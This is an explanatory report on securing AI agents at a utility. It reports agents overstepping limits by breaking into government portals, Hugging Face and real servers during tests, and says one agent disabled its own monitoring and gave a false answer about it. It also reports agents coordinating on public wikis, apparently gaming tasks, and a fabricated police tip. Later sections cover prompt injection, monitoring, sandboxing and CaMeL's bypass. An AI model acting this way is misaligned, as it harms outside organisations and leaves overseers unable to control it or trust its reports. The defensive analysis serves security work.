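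The model chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the agencies note that it more often chooses tools with persuasive descriptions. Whoever writes a description can therefore make the model more likely to choose that tool. Once the agent uses a tool, the tool's owner sees whatever the agent sends to it and can return text that steers the model. Some tools also load new code while they run, so a tool may behave differently after it has passed the utility's checks.

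The agencies advise operators to keep a list of approved tools and versions, recheck them regularly, and describe tools in a standard format without persuasive language. This takes staff time and makes MCP less convenient, because the agent can use only approved connectors instead of any it finds.

### When the provider changes its terms or its model

A provider's data rules can disrupt an operator's work even if no data is lost. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that business customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI was then testing a way to detect misuse while preserving zero retention. Anthropic backed away from its rule two weeks later, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Companies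 had complained that the rule made it hard to use the best models with sensitive information. Anthropic said its new system would eventually offer the protections of zero retention. In the meantime, a utility whose own rules forbade storage by outsiders could not have used Fable 5.

Models change as well. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. A utility that has tested its agent with one version therefore has to test it again with the next. According to the order, a milder problem arose in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A utility asking how someone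 might attack its own controllers could get similar refusals.

### When a government bars the provider

The same court order shows how quickly a government can cut off a provider. The US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

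The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model and told staff that its use was "strictly prohibited". The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed them. The Defense Department gave its units 180 days to do the same. An agency that relied on a Claude agent for daily work and had no substitute ready would have had to hand that work back to staff within days.

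The courts have since disagreed. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under a different law, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

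The dispute is a more direct example of dependence on a provider for federal agencies than for private utilities. Hegseth's announcement told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, and a utility that supplies a base might have thought this covered its maintenance agent. Government lawyers later said in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Until then, a cautious contractor had little choice but to plan for the broader ban.

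The judges also differed over what a provider could do to its customer. The appeals court's majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that once a model is running on defence systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. These findings may be easier to reconcile than the rulings, because a company that cannot access a running model could still design the next one differently. The department can test each new model before using it. A utility that calls a model on the provider's servers is less protected than the department, because the provider can replace or withdraw the model.

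### Choosing where the model runs

The utility has four main options. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though contracts vary.

| Option | Who outside the utility can read prompts | Who can end the service | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | The provider, under its retention rules | The provider | The utility has the least control |
| Private cloud: the model runs in the utility's account with a cloud company | The cloud company, and on some routes the model's maker | The cloud company or the model's maker | Data still leaves the site |
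| Closed model on site | Nobody, if the supplier has no remote access | The supplier, when the licence ends | The utility needs hardware and loses some of the provider's safeguards |
| Open-weight model on site: anyone can download and run it | Nobody | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy | The utility must maintain and secure it alone |

More privacy can mean fewer safety checks. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The court order describes a weaker safeguard in the version for national-security customers. It records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot stop the model. A utility with a model on site would need its own staff to do that monitoring. Running the model on site also does not protect the data that the tools send out.

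The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and trail the best closed models by some months. That gap may hardly matter for reading bulletins and drafting work orders. Resistance to prompt injection matters more, and the utility would have to test it because it varies widely between models. An attacker can also download the open-weight model the utility uses and practise against it without the utility seeing the failed attempts.

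If the utility uses a Chinese company's online model, its data goes to a business that must obey Chinese law. Running downloaded weights on machines with no outside connection sends the developer nothing, but the developer could still have trained the model to behave differently in rare situations that tests miss. No buyer can rule this out for any large model, and in the California case the US government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The buyer's decision therefore depends on how far it trusts the developer and the developer's government. A regulator could also ban the model later, making it unlawful for the utility to use its copy.

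CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to avoid giving sensitive data to AI models, especially those that outside companies host. The utility could follow this advice by using a hosted model to read public bulletins and a smaller model on site to examine the sensor history.

### What to demand in the contract

An operator may acquire an AI supplier without meaning to, because some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to ask vendors how they have built AI into their products, and to negotiate terms that include:

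- a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, along with details of where its AI models run;
- a data-use policy that covers training on the operator's data, where the vendor stores the data, how it encrypts it and which routes it travels;
- the ability to work on site, or without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud;
- conditions for turning AI features on and off, with the operator in control of the switch;
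- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

For cloud contracts, the agencies add clauses on who handles security, how the parties respond to incidents, and what the operator may audit.

Offline operation and the off switch are probably the most valuable of these terms, because the operator can test both before relying on the product, for example by disconnecting it for a day to see what stops. A promise not to train on the operator's data is much harder to check. The off switch is useful only if work can continue without the AI, so the agencies also call for a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. At the utility, the planners would still need to be able to rank repairs themselves.

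These terms would have done little for Vercel, because it had no contract with Context.ai. A large AI provider may also refuse to negotiate with a small water company. Anthropic retreated on data retention after many business customers complained, which suggests that small operators would do better to negotiate as a group.

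## What have agents done in outside systems that nobody asked them to do?

An agent can enter someone else's system because getting in helps with the task its owner gave it. No thief needs to be involved, unlike at Drift and Vercel, where thieves used access that a supplier held. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of such cases in 2026, mostly from their own training, testing and internal use. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

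### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which publishes health statistics. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

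The portal gives statistics to the public, so the agent could get much of its material legitimately. But it also went beyond those statistics, without needing an account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way to get back in.

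Prime Minister Anthony Albanese agreed that there was no sign of access to personal records, but said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not mention this. OpenAI's email to Services Australia had described the test file two weeks earlier, so the company told the public less about this than it had told the agency. The file was harmless, but it shows that the agent could write to a government server as well as read from it.

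The warning was slow to arrive. The dates below come from Information Age and from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
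| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email in their daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | The warning has reached the Prime Minister's office, nine days after the email |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese speaks about the incident publicly |

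OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the break-in and another four to report it. It found the activity only because a more serious incident in July, at the AI company Hugging Face, had prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but concedes it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and says Altman did not mention the break-in.

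The government also lost a weekend between discovering the email and first trying to validate it. Nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI's email arrived.

*Bot Mutiny* reports that the model reached four Australian government systems. The case led to a government taskforce and strengthened the argument for an AI safety law, which the government plans to introduce in 2027.

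### Over-persistence

After failing to get data from one agency, the OpenAI agent moved on to another and got in through a flaw. A human researcher would probably have requested the data formally or reported that it wasn't public. This is an example of over-persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing its task after it should have stopped or asked someone.

Agents need some persistence. Planners would soon stop using the utility's maintenance agent if it gave up whenever a search returned nothing. But a technical fault and a refusal look much alike to a model. "Page not found" and "access denied" are both lines of text from a tool, and in both cases another route may produce the result the user wanted. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks, and rarely for stopping, would teach it to look for that route.

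OpenAI's findings on the Hugging Face incident fit this explanation. According to Fortune (2026), the company's agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible, a lot of time, and a large allowance of reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working on a problem). Operators can respond by limiting an agent's time and tokens and giving it a clear way to report failure.

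In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and one of the agents gave a false answer about it, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI suggested that "benign" over-persistence could be the cause but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Over-persistence might explain why an agent removes an obstacle, but it is a poor explanation for the false answer.

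### Hugging Face and the wikis

In July, agents undergoing internal evaluations at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were again running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. An unreleased research prototype led the effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part. The agents also used publicly exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

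People familiar with the investigation said the hacking went on for days, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. They said OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. This is the most serious of the OpenAI cases described here, and the one in which OpenAI's monitoring was most clearly too slow to help.

Earlier in the year, another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 agent posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message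 boards.

OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. OpenAI then promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour.

Outside researchers soon traced the agents to 12 more websites. On a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, agents made close to 30 edits and left links to help each other with tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages, some to solve a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and the requests wrote one user's access key into a log that anyone could read, Fortune (2026) reported.

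The shared answers look like specification gaming, which Anthropic describes as satisfying the letter of a model's training but not necessarily its spirit. Someone who asks an agent a question about cancer in Iowa presumably wants to know whether it can work out the answer. If the scoring checks only the answer, an agent that copies it from another agent's note scores just as well. The researchers' findings don't establish how OpenAI scored the task, so this is an interpretation.

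The same problem could arise at the utility without any outside website. Suppose managers judged the maintenance agent by the number of overdue inspections and let it edit work orders. The agent could improve its score by closing old orders that no crew had carried out.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less dramatic behaviour that is closer to everyday office work. It groups the cases into four categories:

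- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- Claude used URL shorteners, which give a web page a second address, to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and that one of the databases belonged to a state agency, whose fee Claude did not pay. Some of the other sites belonged to federal and local government bodies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but withheld most of the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

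Most of the cases came from a transcript review that Anthropic began in July. It first looked at cybersecurity tests in which the model should have had no internet access. It then added runs in which the model could reach the internet, including tests that deliberately allow this so that Claude can attempt realistic tasks. Anthropic is still reviewing a larger pool of lower-risk transcripts and its own internal use.

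On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip went to a spam folder, according to Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

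Anthropic says the cases it has found in these categories had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia that was partly luck, because a detective who read the tip might have spent days looking for a witness or questioned an innocent person. This kind of incident is also the hardest of the four to prevent with ordinary security, because Haiku filled in a public form as the form's designers intended, and a check on its access rights would have found nothing wrong.

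Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. In testing, the software blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging but limited evidence because, as with replayed prompt injections, the cases were already known.

### Simulations with a live connection

Claude's more serious break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In all four, the model was told to attack a simulated target. It was also told that it had no internet access, and believed this, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes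 this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests.

The faulty set-up only partly explains the incidents. A model that has been told everything is a simulation has a reason to treat a stranger's server as part of the exercise. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that it was now more likely to hurt someone and attacked anyway. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models never strayed from the exercise, hid evidence or worked with other agents, and in some cases they tried to stop.

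In another test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its practice on internet access.

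### What failed in each case

An agent's judgement can fail, and so can its permissions, isolation and monitoring. Permissions determine what the agent may do, isolation should keep it away from other systems whatever it tries, and monitoring should alert a person in time to stop it.

| Incident | Failures besides the agent's judgement | How they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Monitoring | OpenAI found the break-in after almost eight weeks |
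| Hugging Face | Monitoring | The agents continued for days before OpenAI noticed |
| German wiki | Permissions, monitoring | Agents could post on public sites, and did so thousands of times |
| Philadelphia police tip | Permissions, monitoring | The agent could submit a real form, and the police heard 81 days later |
| Four break-ins during Claude's cyber tests | Isolation, monitoring | A supposedly closed test was open to the internet |
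| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Permissions | Testers left the internet on and the safeguards off |

The classification is rough. For instance, a better barrier would also have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, but OpenAI may have wanted the agent to have web access for its research. Every case involves poor judgement, because a model with perfect judgement would have stopped even when nothing blocked it. Operators cannot repair a model's judgement themselves, but they can narrow its permissions, test its isolation and read its logs.

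In the four test incidents, the outside connection was already there, so the term "sandbox escape", which suggests a model breaking through a barrier, can mislead. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a search of recent internal evaluations that ran inside the company's own sandbox tooling. The search found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. For most operators, misconfiguration is probably a more urgent concern than a model that can break out of a well-configured sandbox.

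### How common is it?

Published figures differ widely. In September Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. Those four amount to about one for every 120 million transcripts searched.

In AISI's test, the rate was nine in 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%.

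Most of the gap probably comes from what the agents were doing. AISI told a model to hack, gave it an internet connection and removed its safeguards. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from agents that had no way to reach an outside system, so they are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it can. Even among the 9.2 million, some transcripts may have contained only a web address. The two searches also count different things, since Anthropic's figure includes only severe break-ins and leaves out cases like the police tip.

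Nobody has published how often agents with web access overstep during ordinary work, which is the figure a utility would most want to know. Anthropic's October report is the closest to this subject, but as Rijo notes, it gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred.

The number of known incidents is also lower than the real number. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs with internet access. The company discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth break-in among them, seven months after it happened. OpenAI's count grew because outsiders searched for more incidents. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote to OpenAI that the company had let METR and another auditor, Redwood, see only one week of data on the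 Hugging Face operation.

The known harm has been small. The agents took statistics and file names, cluttered abandoned websites and wasted some officials' time, though Hugging Face suffered a real break-in. The harm stayed small partly because of where the agents happened to be. An agent that can create a file on a statistics server might do the same on a more important server.

### What carries over to a utility

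The utility's maintenance agent would differ from these agents in reassuring ways. It would run on a released model with its safeguards on, its tasks would usually be possible, and nobody would ask it to attack anything. Anthropic considers the behaviour in the four test incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude has no instructions to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable, but the Medicare agent had no such instructions either. It was doing research, as the maintenance agent does when it looks for a bulletin.

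Suppose the bulletin is behind a supplier's customer login. A well-behaved agent would tell the planner this, but an over-persistent one might find an access key that another customer had posted on a forum, use it, and return with the right advice about the cooling fan. The planner would think the agent had done its job well, and the utility would have to explain to the supplier why there was an unauthorised login from its network.

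Similarly, if the utility's sensor database refused a query, the agent might use a password that an engineer had typed into a maintenance note. The agent has no tool for opening a breaker, so it still could not open one as long as the business network has no path to the controllers. The partner that built Anthropic's tests was wrong about a connection of this kind, so the utility should check the separation by trying to cross it. The utility should test any practice copy of the work-order system the same way before telling an agent that the orders in it are not real.

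Detection may be harder for the utility than it was for the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic could search their transcripts with their own models and specialist staff, and detection still took them weeks or months. A utility has fewer people to read logs, although it also has far fewer runs to check. It also cannot rely on the affected organization to report a problem. The Philadelphia police did not know that the message in their spam folder came from an AI model until Anthropic told them.

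Refusing to deploy agents would not have protected Services Australia, because the agent belonged to someone else. Any utility with a public website is in the same position. It needs an address for security warnings that someone monitors even at weekends, and that person needs to know whom to call.

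## Which technical limits still work when the model decides badly?

The utility cannot know in advance whether its maintenance agent will follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a bulletin, or log in with an access key it finds on a forum, but it can limit the damage from either mistake. Its safeguards should hold even when the model makes the worst request its tools allow. To test this, an engineer can imagine that an attacker has replaced the model and is typing the tool requests by hand. The utility has prevented only what the attacker still cannot do. A line in the prompt telling the agent to stay out of other companies' systems fails this test, because the attacker would ignore it.

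The UK's NCSC gave similar advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC warned organisations against relying solely on the safeguards built into a model. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) adds that the NCSC also warned against relying solely on prompts. The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance.

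### Access for one job at a time

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task takes. The maintenance agent breaks this rule because it can always read the whole sensor history, although a typical job concerns one transformer.

In a tighter design, monitoring software opens a job when a transformer runs warm and requests an access token from a credential service. The token allows its holder to read only that transformer's history, and it expires after, say, 15 minutes. If planted text makes the model try to read the whole database, the database rejects the request. ASD's ACSC recommends using such credentials, which expire when the job is complete, instead of permanent keys.

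The monitoring software or a person has to set the limits of the job. If the model set them, an attacker steering the model could ask for a token that covers everything.

Short-lived tokens would also have been less useful to the thieves in the Drift case, although a thief who stays inside a supplier's systems can keep collecting new ones. Such tokens don't prevent misuse during the job, so an attacker who misleads the agent in those 15 minutes still gets the readings of one transformer.

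The NCSC also suggests keeping credentials out of the agent's reach. The model writes its request without a key, and a proxy (a separate program that relays traffic) adds the key before forwarding it. Injected text cannot make the model reveal a key it has never had, but it can still make the model send a harmful request through the proxy.

### A separate identity for each agent

Many companies let several programs share one service account, so the log records only the account, not which program used it. ASD's ACSC wants each agent to have its own cryptographic identity. The agent's software holds a private key, and a registry lists the matching public key and the agent's approved role. When the agent connects to the work-order system, it signs a fresh message with the private key. The system checks the signature against the registry and rejects any agent or key not listed there. The system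 proves its own identity the same way, so an impostor cannot collect the agent's requests.

Signing each request with the agent's own key makes it hard to impersonate an agent without stealing its key, and lets the utility shut out one misbehaving agent without stopping the others. But a signature proves only which agent sent a request. A confused deputy, an agent tricked into misusing its authority, will sign an attacker's request just as it would its owner's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* similarly says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything it might do there.

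Identifying agents can also help outsiders. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy to attribute, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. With such a label on the Philadelphia murder tip, the police would have known at once that it came from an AI model.

US security standards for AI agents are unfinished. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper that proposed using existing standards such as OAuth as a基础 for identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. Both papers describe planned work and contain no requirements that a utility could test its agent against. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners still described the relevant standards as immature.

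### A check at every call

A permission that was appropriate when granted can later become unsafe. ASD's ACSC describes a fictional agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The company gives an outside scheduling component broad access when the system starts, and the agent then relies on stored permission decisions instead of checking again. An attacker who later takes over the component can therefore use sensitive account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

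The remedy is a gate between the model and its tools. When the model requests a call, the gate checks the agent's identity, the tool and the details of the request against the current policy, and forwards the call only if all of them comply. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that authorises every call this way. At the utility, a gate could allow orders for inspections and refuse any order that takes a transformer out of service.

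ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a list of approved tools, which is a cruder version of the same idea because it does not stop a bad request to an approved tool.

*NOMOS* (2026) compares the two approaches on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks and plants attacks in what they read. NOMOS turns written policies into a gate that checks each call. With the gate, the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell by 8.3 percentage points. With AgentDojo's own tool filter, which picks the tools for each task in advance, it fell by 20.8 points, from 79.2% to 58.3%. The filter removed tools that the harmless tasks needed, and it still let some attacks through because the attacker could misuse the tools that remained. Because a language model picks the tools, the filter also fails the test of the imaginary attacker in a way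 that a fixed list would not.

### Closed networks and protected logs

A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. The NCSC says agents should always run in one. By default, the sandbox should refuse all network connections except those on a list. The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. It ranks the isolation of the computer in a similar way, with dedicated hardware at the top.

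If the utility allowed its agent to reach only the websites of six equipment suppliers, the proxy would block the page request that carried sensor readings to the attacker's server in the earlier example, even if the model had decided to send it.

Data can still leave through an approved site, as EchoLeak showed when it got past Microsoft's list of approved domains. An attacker might also break into one of the six suppliers. Agents may find mistakes in the sandbox's configuration, so the NCSC advises several layers of isolation and regular checks. It also wants operators to be able to halt an agent immediately. Stopping the program may not be enough, so they should also be able to cut the agent's network access and its link to the model.

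Logs need similar protection. ASD's ACSC advises operators to isolate agents so that they cannot write to logs, and to hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. At the utility, the gate and the proxy could send their records to a separate machine that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. This would have prevented the update agent from deleting firewall logs at an employee's request. The logs would also expose a false answer like the one OpenAI's agent gave about weakening its monitoring, because they would not depend on the agent's own account. But logs alone prevent nothing, and a full record of an agent's work contains much of the sensitive data it has read.

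### One-way links and safety systems

The maintenance agent has no tool for opening a breaker, but the utility also needs to be sure that no path leads from the business network to the controllers. It can use a one-way transfer, a link that lets data leave a protected network but lets nothing back in. The strictest kind is a data diode, often an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. The plant sends its readings through the diode to a copy of the database on the business network, and the agent queries the copy. No command can travel back through the fibre because the business network's end has no transmitter.

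A diode is awkward to use because most network software requires the receiver to confirm each message. Programs at both ends have to imitate the confirmations, and the plant gets no real confirmation that a reading arrived. A cheaper arrangement uses a firewall that lets the plant open a connection and push data out, but refuses any connection opened from the business side. This gives the agent no standing access to the plant. However, confirmations do travel back, so the protection depends on the firewall's software and on whoever configured it. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) notes that the NCSC published guidance in May 2026 on cross domain architecture, which covers links between networks with different levels of trust.

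Neither arrangement keeps the data secret once it has left the plant. Engineers also have to close the other ways in, such as a vendor's remote connection or a USB stick. A work order bypasses the diode because a crew carries it to the site.

If an operator puts AI inside the plant, a conventional safety instrumented system can limit the harm. If a model in a pump controller kept raising the pressure, the safety system would open a valve at its preset threshold, whatever the model requested. This works only if the safety system has its own sensor and the AI cannot change the threshold. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers may manipulate AI to bypass safety measures, so it is a poor idea for the AI and the safety system to share a network connection.

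A safety system also does not prevent bad decisions that stay within its limits. The model could wear out the pump by changing its speed all day. It could also repeatedly push the pressure just over the limit, and each safe shutdown would interrupt the service.

### CaMeL

The limits described so far apply to an agent whose model reads instructions and untrusted text together. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates the two. It builds on a design the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads the untrusted text.

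*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in Willison's own earlier design, in which one model plans and another reads documents. In his example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, so text in them cannot change the plan. But the reading model has to find the address there, and planted text can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though the plan has not changed.

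CaMeL handles the same request in five steps.

1. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model never sees the results.
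3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and it returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value that depends on the notes keeps a label that records this.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. Here it finds that the address came from an untrusted source, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

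An attacker who controls the notes can therefore change a value but not add a step. Even if the quarantined model treats the planted text as true, it has no tools to act on it.

Willison also points out a privacy benefit. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own machine can do it, and the provider of the privileged model never sees the data. The utility could use a hosted model to write the plan and keep its sensor readings on site.

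CaMeL's protection reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. In its original evaluation, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Other researchers have since measured much larger losses, at least with small models. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a fall from 64% to 30% with GPT-4o-mini. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The SecureClaw system, which keeps the ordinary agent loop and puts checks around it, completed 59.

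*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, which completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 tasks, the failure was unrelated to security, because the model's program was allowed to run but did not do what the user wanted. A better model might fix these failures. In 17 others, both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it refused a harmless plan. A better model could avoid some of those refusals, but only if there is a permitted way to do the task.

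*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on stronger models. It uses AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that are the closest here to the utility's work. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The policies on data were switched off, so these drops show the effect of the separation alone. The CaMeL agents also needed a description of what each tool returns, because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any output.

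### When protected agents talk to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL. They built a system in which a coordinating agent directs a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same data to an outside address.

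The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinator then included the summary in its message to the messaging agent, which treats everything from the coordinator as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted text and added an email to the outsider, so the system leaked the data even though each agent had followed its rules.

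The proposed fix splits each message into instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests, this stopped the remaining attacks, which had been rare, but lowered AssetOpsBench scores by a further 3.2 points on average. An operator that buys a protected version of each of its agents therefore can't assume that the whole system is protected.

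### FIDES and the Rule of Two

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that also labels data but plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance. Its planning model sees trusted results as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it under a name such as "email 1", and the planning model can pass the name on without reading the contents.

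FIDES labels data to record whether it is trusted and who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, FIDES can check that no action with consequences results from untrusted text and that information goes only to people allowed to read it.

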